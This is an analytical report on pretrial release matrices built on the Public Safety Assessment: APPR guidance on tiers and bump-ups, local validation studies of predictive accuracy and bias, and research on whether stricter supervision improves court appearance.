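APPR's guide *Promoting Success* advises that the conditions in a matrix should be ones that research has proven to work. It gives monitoring for the people least likely to succeed as an example, even though it calls the results on monitoring mixed. The guide acknowledges minimal evidence for electronic monitoring and similar conditions and advises judges to use them sparingly, if at all.

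Tier names also have no standard meaning. In a Tuolumne County matrix published by California Courts (2024), both "enhanced" and "intensive" monitoring involve monthly check-ins, and the main difference is that intensive monitoring may include electronic monitoring. "Intensive" supervision in New Orleans requires four contacts a month. The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, an undated California example, puts defendants with an FTA score of 4 and an NCA score of 5 in a "moderate" tier with phone check-ins.

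### From the DMF to the Release Conditions Matrix

The first places to use the PSA had a Decision Making Framework (DMF), which matched each combination of scores and charges to a recommended decision, such as detention or money bail. Arnold Ventures replaced it with the Release Conditions Matrix (RCM) when it made the PSA publicly available in 2018. Judges are supposed to decide on release under state and federal law before using the RCM to choose conditions.

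Many early sites kept their old frameworks. In spring 2021, Arnold Ventures and APPR issued *Responsible Use of the PSA* for those sites and others that had copied them. The two organizations asked courts to remove four things from any matrix.

Arnold Ventures and APPR wanted release matrices to stop recommending detention, arguing that a PSA score alone could not justify it because detention requires legal grounds and a hearing. They also wanted money conditions removed, because these had not improved court appearance or safety and disproportionately kept poor people and people of colour in jail. They opposed bump-ups, which automatically move a person to a stricter tier because of the charge or another fixed criterion. They also advised against red and orange cells, which could alarm judges needlessly.

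APPR gives a weak reason for the advice on colours. In *High-Fidelity Implementation*, it argues that even people with the highest scores are more likely to succeed than to fail. At the original sites, this was true for court appearance but not for arrests. Of people with an FTA score of 6, 65 percent had no warrant for missing court, while only 47 percent of people with an NCA score of 6 avoided a new arrest. Plain cells are still reasonable, because red shading adds no information to the success rate printed beside the score.

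Some systems separate the detention decision from release conditions without relying on the PSA's rules. California Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2020), which uses Ohio's tool, lets a judge consider the score when deciding whether to detain someone legally eligible for detention. The matrix then covers people the judge releases.

Courts can keep using the PSA without following the 2021 advice. APPR's May 2022 rules list the nine factors, the scoring formula and automated calculation among the core requirements. They put everything about the matrix under "best practices", including the ban on detention and money conditions. A court therefore may not change how many points a pending charge adds, but it can choose almost any consequence for the resulting score.

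### The dispute over serious charges

Because the FTA and NCA scores don't account for the current charge, a matrix that relies on them alone can recommend unsupervised release for someone accused of murder. The Metropolitan Crime Commission, a New Orleans watchdog group, studied nine months of bail settings and found that 29 percent of murder suspects and 38 percent of rape suspects were at Level I, Perlstein reported in July 2019.

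The study followed a pharmacy robbery in which two men allegedly tied up employees and exchanged fire with police, wounding an officer. The suspects, aged 18 and 26, were both placed at Level I. The city's grid places any 18-year-old with no record at that level, because a violent first charge adds too few points for a flag. The rule that raises the tier for flagged defendants therefore doesn't apply to a first arrest, however serious. A magistrate commissioner still set bail at more than $1 million for each man.

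It is harder to explain why an 18-year-old was at Level III after arrests for dozens of car burglaries and thefts, but at Level I after he was arrested while on bail over a drive-by shooting with four victims. With the earlier case pending, he would have had a failure-to-appear score of 2 and a new-criminal-activity score of at least 4, which would put him at Level III or higher before any flag was applied. Staff may not have counted the earlier case as pending, or the city may have been using a different grid.

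The city replied that 92 percent of people recommended for release had finished their pretrial period without a new arrest. That average covers everyone recommended for release, so it is weak evidence about those accused of violence. The commission's figures cover the charges people faced but not what they did after release. Settling the argument would require comparing rearrest rates for people at the same level with and without a violent charge.

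APPR notes in its matrix guide that many places add instructions for serious charges, such as having the judge consider a higher tier, or the highest, for certain violent offences, whatever the scores. In its 2021 guidance, however, it rejects any automatic increase based on the seriousness of the charge. The two positions are compatible if "consider" leaves the judge a real choice. A printed note beside every robbery charge may still work much like an automatic increase, especially when the judge has only a few minutes for each case.

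APPR argues against automatic increases partly because no reliable research, it says, shows that people with more serious charges are more likely to miss court or be rearrested, so raising their tier weakens the link between the score and the conditions. It also argues that the law requires individual decisions and that too many exceptions would make the rule meaningless. An increase based on the police charge is also only as reliable as that charge, which was the problem Lum and colleagues found in San Francisco.

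A judge has to consider how bad a failure would be as well as how likely it is. A 5 percent chance of another shooting may deserve a stronger response than a 30 percent chance of another shoplifting arrest. The law also requires judges to consider the nature of the offence. Matrices generally combine risk with the severity of the charge, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Pretrial*. Its sample matrix, from Mesa County, Colorado, has a presumption of detention only for violent felonies.

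This argument supports considering the charge somewhere, but it does not show that an extra meeting with pretrial staff would prevent a shooting. APPR's approach at least makes the judge explain the concern and choose a condition that addresses it, such as an order to stay away from the alleged victim.

### Older rules still in use

Montana's March 2026 matrix uses the new name but keeps several of the old features. A second drunk-driving charge, or a charge of assaulting or strangling a partner or family member, automatically raises any lower recommendation to Level 2. The second drunk-driving charge also brings substance testing. A judge may add a secured money condition at Level 3 unless the offence is minor, and at any level when the charge is serious or violent or the PSA shows a violence flag.

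In New Jersey, certain charges lead to a recommendation against release. In 2021, the same year as the guidance against such recommendations, a New Jersey Courts directive changed the wording on PSA reports to make those charges clearer, including attempts and conspiracies. The directive did not change the scores or recommendations.

Davis County, Utah, still uses the bump-up in a matrix with a modern title. The Utah Courts' undated *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* tells staff to supervise people at a higher level for violent, "step-up" and "maximum" offences, and attributes this mechanism to the PSA. The current PSA has no such mechanism, so any such increase comes from a local framework.

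San Luis Obispo County, California, still used the old title in August 2021, but its rule was softer. Under the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA) Decision-Matrix Framework (DMF)* (2021), staff consider the violence flag when they set monitoring conditions, but the flag does not trigger a fixed increase. In practice, this is closer to APPR's advice than Utah's newer-sounding document is.

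New Orleans was still using its matrix in June 2024. The Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) describes it as a tool that judges and local officials made for their own court to inform decisions about both detention and release. The card also warns judges that the PSA, though valid for domestic violence cases, does not predict whether someone will kill. Prosecutors may have a separate police checklist for that risk.

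### How much the charge outweighs the score

The best evidence on how officials balance risk against charge comes from Indiana. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* (Lowder, Kamara and Kent, 2023) collected matrices from 29 counties that had state pretrial certification or were applying for it, a response rate of 88.6 percent. All the counties used the same risk tool, so differences between their matrices reflected local choices. The study used a structured protocol to code which release options each matrix offered and how heavily it weighted each input.

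The matrices gave the current charge more weight than the risk score. The researchers estimated that if judges followed the matrices at typical rates, risk scores would account for only 20 to 36 percent of the variation in decisions. They based this estimate on the design of the matrices, not on observed rulings.

An invented example shows how the share can fall so low. A matrix has three risk levels and three charge classes, each numbered 0 to 2, and all nine combinations are equally common. A committee sets the tier at the risk level plus twice the charge class. The variance from risk is 2/3, and the variance from the doubled charge class is four times as large, 8/3. Risk therefore explains 20 percent of the total variance of 10/3. With equal weights, it would explain half. If judges depart from the matrix for reasons unrelated to risk, the share drops further.

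So a county can adopt an accurate tool and still make decisions mostly by charge. Lowder and colleagues warned that this may limit how well the tools help courts manage risk. The finding applies less directly to a matrix that follows APPR's design, which has no charge axis, but each bump-up makes such a matrix more like Indiana's.

### When a tier has no service behind it

A tier that requires supervision needs staff to provide it. The San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, a 50-year-old nonprofit, had done that job in the city for decades. Solinsky Duryea (2026), in *S.F.’s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn’t ready*, reported on 23 September that the nonprofit had mostly stopped taking new clients. The city and courts had decided to end its annual contract, and no other organisation was ready to take over.

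The decision came amid a dispute over how well the nonprofit worked. *New data raises questions about San Francisco’s decision to replace $8M nonprofit* (Vân Neely, 2026) described the city's plan to replace the $8 million service with a $12.7 million programme of its own, and court data that cast doubt on the nonprofit's success. The old service wound down before the new one could start.

Alameda County's pretrial programme was also in doubt that month. *Alameda County judge pleads for $3M to continue helping out-of-custody defendants* (Fernandez, 2026) reported that the presiding judge was asking county supervisors to keep funding a pilot that the chief probation officer wanted to take over.

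If a county has no supervision provider, a judge who gets a recommendation for supervised release has to find another agency, release the person with less support, or keep them in jail. The Bureau of Justice Assistance advises officials to count how many people fall in each cell of their matrix, because those counts determine how much supervision the county must be able to deliver.

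## How well the scores predict missed court dates and rearrest

A matrix that gives closer supervision to people with higher scores makes sense only if those people miss court or are rearrested more often. Researchers have found this in nearly every place they have checked, but the differences are moderate. Roughly half of the people with the highest failure-to-appear score still attend every hearing.

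### How a local validation works

In a validation, researchers calculate scores for people in one jurisdiction's past cases and check what happened next. *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues, 2023) reports a validation for Fulton County, Georgia, done while the county was deciding whether to adopt the tool.

The researchers started with all 51,867 jail bookings from 2017 and 2018. They dropped 10,517 that the PSA does not cover, such as bookings of juveniles and of people held only for a probation violation, and another 7,446 with gaps in the court data. That left 33,904 people. The county kept 13,695 in custody or moved them to custody elsewhere, so they had no real chance to miss court or commit a new offence outside. The final sample was the 20,209 who got out, or 39 percent of the original bookings. By the end of 2019,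 16 percent of this group had missed a court date, 24 percent had a new arrest and 7 percent had a new arrest for violence.

The researchers then checked whether the failure rate rises from one score to the next, and used the AUC to measure how well the scores rank people. Finally, they looked for differences by race and sex.

### Results from 12 places

Four studies in the table below cover places outside Georgia in some detail. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) examined felony cases in the county around Albuquerque, and *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) did the same for two other New Mexico court districts. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) studied Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland. *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment*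 (Brittain, Georges and Martin, 2021) studied Volusia County, Florida. The other figures come from two APPR summaries, *PSA Research* and *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021), which sometimes give only a lower limit or a verbal rating.

| Place | Cases from | People or cases | AUC, missed court | AUC, new arrest | AUC, violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Reported 2018 | Over 168,000 | Above 0.64 | Above 0.64 | Above 0.64 |
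| Harris County, Texas | 2017–19 | Over 60,000 | 0.55 | Above 0.60 | Above 0.60 |
| Lucas County, Ohio | 2012–18 | Nearly 50,000 | Above 0.60 | Above 0.60 | Above 0.60 |
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico | 2017–23 | 22,387 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Fulton County, Georgia | 2017–18 | 20,209 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Volusia County, Florida | 2016–17 | 15,931 | "Fairly well" | "Fairly well" | – |
| Kane County, Illinois | 2016–19 | Over 13,000 | "Good" | "Fair" | "Fair" |
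| Two New Mexico districts | 2019–24 | 10,872 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Multnomah County, Oregon | 2023–25 | 7,077 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| McLean County, Illinois | 2016–20 | Over 6,000 | "Moderate to strong" | "Moderate to strong" | "Weak" |
| Pierce County, Washington | 2017–18 | About 4,100 | Below 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Thurston County, Washington | 2017–18 | 3,066 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

APPR puts all three Kentucky AUCs above 0.64 and says that no PSA study it reviewed found an AUC above 0.68, but Severson and colleagues quote a range of 0.67 to 0.70 for Kentucky.

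Verbal ratings such as "good" and "fair" are unreliable. An AUC of 0.64 is "good" in the 2024 New Mexico report and "fair" in the 2025 one, though both cite the benchmarks that Desmarais and Singh proposed in 2013. The AUC itself is more reliable. Lovins and Magnuson note that values above 0.70 are rare for any criminal justice tool.

In Volusia County, Brittain and colleagues found that regression models combining the scores with race, gender and time in jail left much of the variation in missed court dates and new arrests unexplained.

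### What each score stands for

Three of the studies provide enough data to compare failure rates at every score. The figures are percentages. Those for Bernalillo come from adding up the study's counts for each cell of the matrix.

| Score | Missed court: Bernalillo | Missed court: two N.M. districts | Missed court: Multnomah | New arrest: Bernalillo | New arrest: two N.M. districts | New arrest: Multnomah |
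|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 17 | 26 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 24 | 27 | 28 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| 4 | 30 | 37 | 35 | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| 5 | 38 | 50 | 44 | 29 | 34 | 30 |
| 6 | 45 | 52 | 43 | 30 | 40 | 32 |

People at the top of each scale missed court or were rearrested three to five times as often as people at the bottom, but the rates rise unevenly between scores. In Multnomah, the rate of missed court dates rose 11 percentage points between scores of 1 and 2 but only 2 points between 2 and 3. A matrix that put scores of 2 and 3 in different tiers there would separate people who miss court at almost the same rate. In McLean County, Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found some evidence of the same unevenness on the FTA scale, but mostly regular steps on the NCA scale.

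The same score also corresponds to different rates in different places. Among people with an NCA score of 6, 30 percent had a new arrest in Bernalillo, compared with 53 percent in New Jersey for people arrested in 2018, according to APPR. The developers' figure was 55 percent. Part of the gap comes from what researchers count. For instance, the PSA's definition of a new arrest includes citations and summonses, but the Multnomah study counted only new jail bookings. A judge in Albuquerque who relied on the developers' rate would still expect almost twice as many arrests as the Bernalillo study recorded.

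In Bernalillo's figures, most cases with the highest FTA score, 6, had no missed hearing on record. Defendants missed at least one hearing in 934 of the 2,062 cases, or 45 percent. A few of the defendants in the other 1,128 cases may have had no further hearing to attend.

Defendants missed court in 5,629 cases, and 4,695 of these (83 percent) involved a score of 5 or below. If the county had offered a ride or a phone call only to people with a score of 6, it would have reached one in six of those who later missed court.

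The new arrests were often for minor offences. Among people in Bernalillo with an NCA score of 6, 30 percent had a new arrest, 18 percent had a new arrest for a felony, and fewer than 3 percent had one for a felony in the three most serious classes. In half of all cases with a new arrest, the new charge was less serious than the original.

### Is rearrest easier to predict than missed court?

The scores usually predict new arrests slightly better than missed court dates. The AUC was higher for new arrests in Fulton, Pierce, Thurston, Multnomah, Lucas and Harris counties. The gap was 0.03 or less in Fulton, Thurston and Multnomah, but Harris County's failure-to-appear (FTA) score was barely better than chance. The FTA score did better than the new-arrest score in Bernalillo, the two other New Mexico districts and Kane County.

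One likely reason for the usual pattern is that the NCA scale uses more information. It draws on seven facts and can produce 14 point totals, while the FTA scale draws on four facts and can produce eight.

Missed court dates depend on the court as well as the person, and a score based on a person's record can't account for a later change in court rules. In March 2022, the New Mexico Supreme Court required status hearings for defendants who were not in custody. Severson and Ferguson counted 21 such hearings in their data from 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 in 2022 and 2023. The share of defendants who missed court rose from about 20 percent before the pandemic to about 30 percent during it, and they think the added hearings were probably the main cause. The rearrest rate did not change significantly.

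Gaps in arrest data can make a score look weaker than it is. The Kane and McLean researchers had no statewide criminal records, so they missed arrests made elsewhere, which may be why the NCA score looked weaker than the FTA score in Kane.

How well the scores predict may also depend on the type of case, though the evidence conflicts. In Multnomah the FTA score had an AUC of 0.63 for people charged with misdemeanours and 0.59 for people charged with felonies, and the NCA score showed a similar drop. Lovins and Magnuson suspect that felony cases last longer and so give everyone more chances to miss court or be rearrested. But the New Mexico studies covered only felonies and produced some of the highest AUCs for missed court in the table.

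In *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) found weak results for the FTA score and advised the county to limit its use of the score when deciding who gets services. They also suggested adding a tool that measures circumstances that can change, which the PSA does not measure.

The violence flag performs worst. In Multnomah it marked 485 of the 7,077 people, and about 49 of them, or one in ten, had a new arrest for violence. So did about 382 people without the flag, which means the flag missed nearly nine in ten of the people later arrested for violence. The county had already decided not to show the flag to judges.

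Some of this weakness comes from reducing the violence score to a yes-or-no flag, the only form of the score that judges see. In Bernalillo, the full six-step score had an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.57 for the flag. The Fulton study tested the full score, which helps explain its higher AUC of 0.65.

### Differences by race and sex

To look for differences between groups, researchers compare both the AUCs and the failure rates at each score.

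| Place | Black and white people | Men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Equal for arrests; the FTA score understated the risk for Black people | No bias found |
| Harris | Equal for arrests; small, inconsistent differences for missed court | Equal for arrests |
| Lucas | Equal for arrests; at low FTA scores Black people missed court more often, and at the highest less often | Equal for arrests; women's rate of missed dates rose more slowly with the score |
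| Kane | Modest differences, with measures that contradict one another | Same |
| McLean | Weak evidence that the scores work equally well | Same |
| Fulton | No sign that scores overstate risk for people of colour | No sign of bias |
| Pierce and Thurston | No significant differences | Same |
| Bernalillo | No significant difference in AUC | Same |
| Multnomah | Somewhat lower AUCs for Black people | Somewhat lower AUCs for women |

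Findings on sex differences in missed court dates are less consistent than those on arrests, and no direction holds everywhere. *Where's the bias* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) found that men and women in Kentucky missed court at equal rates. In Multnomah, Lovins and Magnuson concluded that the failure-to-appear (FTA) score works similarly for both sexes, since the AUCs were 0.64 for men and 0.62 for women. But women there missed court more often than men at every score. The rates were 21 percent for women and 13 percent for men at a score of 1, and 56 and 40 percent at a score of 6. The gap at a score of 1, with 586 women and 2,151 men, is too large to be explained by chance. A judge in Multnomah who reads a woman's score as if it were a man's will underestimate how much help she may need to get to court.

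In Bernalillo, Native American defendants had lower rearrest rates than other people with the same NCA scores, so the score overstates their risk. The county's 2021 validation found the same pattern. The violence flag had an AUC of 0.53 for Black defendants, with a margin of error that included 0.5, so it may be no better than guessing for them. The 2025 New Mexico study couldn't test for racial differences because the records lacked race or ethnicity for 65 percent of the sample.

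A calibrated score, one that corresponds to the same rearrest rate in every group, can still burden groups unequally. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, half of those with a high score and a tenth of those with a low score are rearrested. The first group has 40 people with high scores, and the second has 20. In the first group, 74 people stay free of arrest, and 20 of them, or 27 percent, had a high score. In the second, 82 people stay free of arrest, and 10 of them, or 12 percent, had a high score. People who stay free of arrest are therefore more than twice as likely to face strict conditions if they belong to the first group. Lucas County showed this kind of pattern, with more of these false alarms among Black people.

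### Arrest records as a measure of crime

All these tests rely on arrests being an accurate measure of who commits crime. The Pretrial Justice Institute, once a leading advocate of risk tools, withdrew its support in 2020, arguing that tools built on arrest and conviction data carry racial inequality in policing into court decisions.

Validation can't resolve this objection, because the flaw would affect both the scores and the outcomes. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 people on pretrial release, 300 of whom commit an offence. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second, making 150 arrests and 75 arrests. Residents of the first also have longer records from past policing, and therefore higher scores. A researcher would find that people with higher scores are arrested more often, and that each score corresponds to the same arrest rate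 in both places. The tool would pass validation, even though residents of both neighbourhoods offended at the same rate.

Silver, DeMichele and colleagues (2024), in *Justice involvement prediction as individuals age*, accept that some evidence supports criticism of the tools for racial bias, though several of them also work on PSA validations. *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings?*, a study of four Arizona counties, found that race or ethnicity affected people's FTA scores and most of the PSA's factors. This finding alone does not prove that policing caused the difference.

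Defenders of the tools mostly respond by comparing them with the alternatives. A judge without a score reads the same criminal record, and Severson and colleagues argue that unaided judges face the same limits on prediction and may add biases of their own. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, replying in 2021 to organisations that had changed their minds, warned that reforms without risk tools might also fail to reduce detention or racial disparities. These are good reasons to compare a tool with what would replace it, but they don't make arrests a better measure of crime.

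A more direct reply is to change the score's inputs. DeMichele, Inkpen, Silver and Walker (2023) recalculated NCA scores in one large jurisdiction using only the past one to ten years of a person's criminal history, whereas the PSA counts convictions and sentences from a person's whole adult life. According to APPR, fewer Black people then scored as high risk, and the tool predicted rearrest just as well. This suggests the PSA could rely less on old policing without losing accuracy, at least when accuracy is measured by rearrest.

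Researchers could also rely more on outcomes that depend less on where police patrol, such as violent offences, which police often learn about from victims, and missed court dates, which judges record. But the PSA generally predicts these outcomes less well.

### People in jail and people under supervision

Validations leave out detained people, who made up 40 percent of the people with scores in Fulton County. If the detained people had been released and had missed court at the same rate as the others, the rate for everyone would be 16 percent. If they had missed court twice as often, it would be 22 percent. The data can't show which rate is closer to the true one.

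The detained group had longer records. Seventy percent had a misdemeanour conviction, compared with 47 percent of those released, and 27 percent had another charge pending, compared with 16 percent. But nearly 40 percent of the detained had an FTA score of 1 or 2, and about 10 percent of the released had a 5 or 6. How this affects a validation depends on why judges and jails held people. If they held the people who seemed riskiest at each score, the recorded rates are too low, especially at the top of the scale. If they held people who couldn't pay bail, those left out may differ little from those released.

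Some samples may include people who were never released before trial. Lovins and Magnuson selected people in Multnomah whose cases had closed, included each person once, and used the first score in the case. None of these rules requires release. If people who stayed in jail are among the 7,077, they would count as having missed no court dates, which would lower the failure rates. Severson and colleagues say they kept only released defendants, but their sample description lists 83 percent as released before trial.

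Supervision can hide risk in a different way. Suppose that without supervision, 40% of people with a score of 5 would miss court, compared with 25% of people with a score of 3. If the court supervises only the people with a 5, and this cuts their rate to 30%, the gap between the groups shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5. The score would look much less accurate even though it correctly identified the higher-risk group, and more effective supervision would make it look even worse.

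Judges had ordered supervision for 39 percent of the sample in the two New Mexico districts. After the researchers adjusted for supervision level, time on release and differences between courts, each additional point on the FTA scale was still associated with 25 percent lower odds of attending court, and each point on the NCA scale with 16 percent lower odds of avoiding a new arrest. This is only partly reassuring, because the adjustment can't account for a judge's decision to supervise one person and not another based on something said at the hearing.

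Scoring cases from before a court adopted the PSA avoids part of the problem. Judges in Fulton set conditions without seeing a PSA score, so the score itself could not have led to closer supervision. But they did see the criminal records used to calculate it, which could have affected the conditions they set.

### How far validation has gone

APPR advises courts to validate the PSA before using it or, if they can't, after one year, and then again every few years. This is a best practice, not a core requirement, so a court can skip validation and still comply with the terms of use. NAPSA's standards recommend revalidating every two to three years. Multnomah adopted the PSA in June 2023 and published its validation in January 2026, about two and a half years later.

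California law requires counties to validate their pretrial risk tools. Sonoma County's *Sonoma SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2023) quotes the state's definition of validation, which requires scientifically accepted methods for measuring how accurately and reliably a tool assesses the risks of missed court dates and new offences. Counties must also test for bias, as Sacramento County Probation's *Sacramento SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2022) explains. The state gave its Judicial Council money to help pilot courts do this work.

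Nobody seems to keep a full count of PSA validations. APPR's research page summarises checks in nine places. Published studies also cover Volusia, Multnomah, Pennington, the two New Mexico districts, Sonoma, Sacramento, San Francisco (Skog and Lacoe, 2021, *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*) and Missoula (Missoula County, 2023). New Jersey and Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, tested the scores as part of wider evaluations. That makes at least 19 places, although some, like Fulton, ran the check before deciding whether to use the tool. The 2019–20 inventory of risk tools listed five states and 59 counties that used the PSA, and more have joined since. Most jurisdictions that use the PSA have probably not published a validation of their own.

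Many of the existing studies also come from people connected with the tool. The Arnold foundation paid for the published Kentucky study and the Fulton study. Lowenkamp, one of the PSA's two developers, co-wrote the Lucas County revalidation. He and his coauthors could not reproduce the results of a 2016 report on the same county. Studies done for public bodies in New Mexico and Multnomah have found similar accuracy, so funding does not seem to explain the main result.

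In the latest check of the federal courts' tool, the PTRA, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp reported that it remains valid and proposed additional factors that could make it more useful to officers and judges (Federal Probation, September 2024). Lowenkamp works for the federal probation and pretrial office, so this was largely an internal review.

The PSA adds two NCA points for anyone aged 22 or younger, but in Bernalillo that factor had no measurable link with rearrest in either the 2021 or the 2024 study. Severson and Ferguson advised officials to investigate and then consider changing the points or the age limit, or dropping the factor. The PSA's core requirements forbid all of those changes, but the county could use its matrix to place affected people in a lower tier.

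Few validation studies examine the recommended tiers. Lovins and Magnuson explicitly excluded Multnomah's supervision levels from their study. Missoula County, however, compared failure rates by recommendation as well as by score, and Severson and Ferguson did so in detail for Bernalillo. The next table shows outcomes for released people at each recommended tier, whether or not the judge followed the recommendation.

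| Recommended tier in Bernalillo | Cases | Missed court | New arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROR | 6,050 | 11% | 9% |
| Monitoring level 1 | 2,926 | 19% | 15% |
| Monitoring level 2 | 3,526 | 29% | 20% |
| Monitoring level 3 | 4,895 | 29% | 23% |
| Monitoring level 4 | 1,011 | 29% | 27% |
| Detention or maximum conditions (level 4 from April 2023) | 3,979 | 41% | 30% |

The tiers separate people by their rate of new arrests, but levels 2, 3 and 4 have the same rate of missed court dates. The matrix produces much of this pattern. For people with an FTA score of 4, the recommended tier rises from level 1 to the maximum as the NCA score rises from 2 to 6, yet between 29 and 31 percent missed court at every one of those NCA scores. These figures could mean that closer monitoring kept people in the higher tiers from missing court more often, or that the NCA score has little bearing on court attendance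 and the extra monitoring made no difference to it.

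## Whether stricter supervision tiers improve court appearance

The rate of missed court dates is flat across Bernalillo County's upper tiers, which doesn't settle whether closer monitoring helps people get to court. Release matrices are based on the assumption that it does, with more contact in the higher tiers to offset higher risk. Validation studies can't test that assumption because they compare people with different scores. Testing it requires comparing similar people who receive different amounts of supervision.

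### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

MDRC, a nonprofit research organisation, came closest to such a test. Valentine and Picard (2023), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Varying Intensities of Pretrial Supervision*, studied cases that began between January 2017 and June 2019 in two western jurisdictions, a populous urban area and a sparsely populated rural county. Both used a tool other than the PSA, which drew on an interview as well as official records and gave one score from 0 to 82. Local matrices combined this score with the charge to recommend a level of supervision.

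| Level | Court reminders | Contact with pretrial staff |
|---|---|---|
| None (urban site only) | No | None |
| Low | Yes | Check-in after each court appearance |
| Medium | Yes | The same, plus at least one in-person meeting a month |
| High (rural site only) | Yes | The same, plus at least three in-person meetings a month |

For one group of charges, a score of 50 led to a recommendation of low-intensity supervision and a score of 51 to medium. For another group, the cutoff was 37. The study used regression discontinuity, which tests whether attendance jumps at the cutoff, as it should if the extra monthly meeting helped. Valentine and Picard subtracted the relevant cutoff from every score, so that all the cutoffs became zero. They then fitted one trend to people below the cutoff and another to people above it, mostly using scores within 10 to 20 points, and measured the gap between the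 two trends at the cutoff.

The table gives the estimates at the cutoff, in percent, for people the courts released. Each pair lists the lighter supervision level first. Follow-up lasted until the case ended for court appearances and six months for other outcomes.

| Comparison | Attended every court date | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| None against low | 67.3 and 66.2 | 80.8 and 83.0 |
| Low against medium | 65.5 and 65.5 | 67.3 and 67.9 |
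| Medium against high | 59.2 and 61.5 | 47.6 and 52.1 |

None of the six differences is statistically significant. The scores strongly predicted rearrest and modestly predicted missed court appearances, but the added supervision did not visibly offset the added risk.

A recommendation can affect court appearance only if it changes the supervision people get. In the urban area, judges chose the supervision level and often went higher than the matrix advised. Of the people just on the "no supervision" side of the line, 59 percent got supervision anyway, and 28 percent got more than the low level. Just across the line, 87 percent got supervision. In the comparison of low with medium supervision, which pooled both sites, only 36 percent of those recommended for low got it, and another 36 percent got medium. On the other side of that line, 80 percent got the recommended medium level.

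The rural county followed its matrix much more closely. Judges there decided only whether to order supervision, and pretrial staff applied the level in the matrix. Staff assigned the recommended level to about 85 percent of people recommended for medium intensity and 83 percent of those recommended for high. This makes the comparison of one monthly meeting with three the cleanest of the set. Even so, the researchers knew only which level staff had assigned, and had to assume that the meetings took place.

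### How firm the null result is

Valentine and Picard conclude that lighter supervision was "as effective" as heavier supervision. That is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference, because a small study can miss a real difference. They describe their approach as a non-inferiority test, which normally sets a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness that a court would accept (say 5 percentage points), and checks whether the data rule out a bigger loss. They give no margin with their results, and the significance levels they report are for ordinary tests of difference.

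Those significance levels allow a rough calculation of the uncertainty. For court appearance in the rural county, high supervision had an estimated advantage of 2.3 points over medium, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 8 points, so the true effect could range from a loss of nearly 6 points to a gain of about 10. The margin is about 6 points for the comparison of no supervision with low supervision. For the pooled comparison of low with medium, the arrest figures imply a margin of about 4 points.

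Another weakness of the urban comparison is that the recommendation raised the share of people under supervision by only 27.5 percentage points. If supervision raised attendance by 10 points among the people it reached, the gap in attendance at the cutoff would be less than 3 points, well within the margin of error.

Pretrial law requires judges to choose the least restrictive conditions that will serve the purpose, so stricter supervision has to be justified. A county needs evidence that three meetings a month work better than one, and the MDRC study does not provide it. In medicine the burden is on the milder option, since a hospital that wants to replace a standard drug with a milder one must show that patients won't do worse.

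Release rates also changed at the cutoffs. In the rural county, 71 percent of people just on the medium side were released from jail, compared with 57 percent just on the high side. Someone in jail can't skip court, so when the researchers included people who were never released, the high-intensity group appeared to do nearly 10 points better on court appearance. The advantage shrank to 2.3 points among people who were released.

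Restricting the comparison to released people creates a different problem, because the two groups were then selected differently. If the county kept the least reliable people in jail, those it released to high-intensity supervision would have been more reliable, which should have made that level look more effective than it was. If it mainly held people who couldn't afford bail, the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

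The design is the strongest available for this question short of a well-run randomized trial, but its results apply only to people with scores near a cutoff. Someone with a score of 75 might respond differently. In their later synthesis, *Can Less Restrictive Monitoring Be as Effective at Ensuring Compliance*, Anderson and Skemer (2024) describe the people in MDRC's studies as low to moderate risk and caution that the findings may not apply beyond that group.

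That description fits the rural group poorly. Near the line between medium and high supervision, about 40 percent of released people missed a court date and about half had a new arrest within six months. In Bernalillo and Multnomah counties, only people with the top two FTA scores missed court that often. MDRC's *Rethinking Pretrial Release*, a shorter overview of the same studies, calls the rural group "higher-risk". The caution still applies to the extremes of the scale, but the study includes people whom most matrices would place in an upper tier.

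### Two lotteries in Philadelphia

Philadelphia ran randomised trials of supervision intensity in 1996, as it introduced guidelines for releasing people it would previously have held in jail. *Restoring Accountability in Pretrial Release* (Goldkamp and White, 1998) describes the trials, which covered 845 people between August and November. The last digit of an identification number determined each person's version of supervision, and the researchers followed everyone for 16 weeks.

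| Group | Lighter version | Stricter version | Missed court | New arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium risk, 369 people | Weekly automated phone check-in | The same, plus a staff call the night before court | 22% and 20% | 9% and 11% |
| High risk, 476 people | Twice-weekly phone check-in | The same, plus a meeting three days before court, with a home visit for anyone who skipped it | 23% and 26% | 16% and 14% |

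The differences in missed court appearances are small and point in both directions. Random assignment should make this the best evidence, but each comparison has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Many people also ignored the supervision, and the agency could not enforce the rules. Among people required to phone in, the share who did so fell from 61 percent in the first week to 19 percent by week 16.

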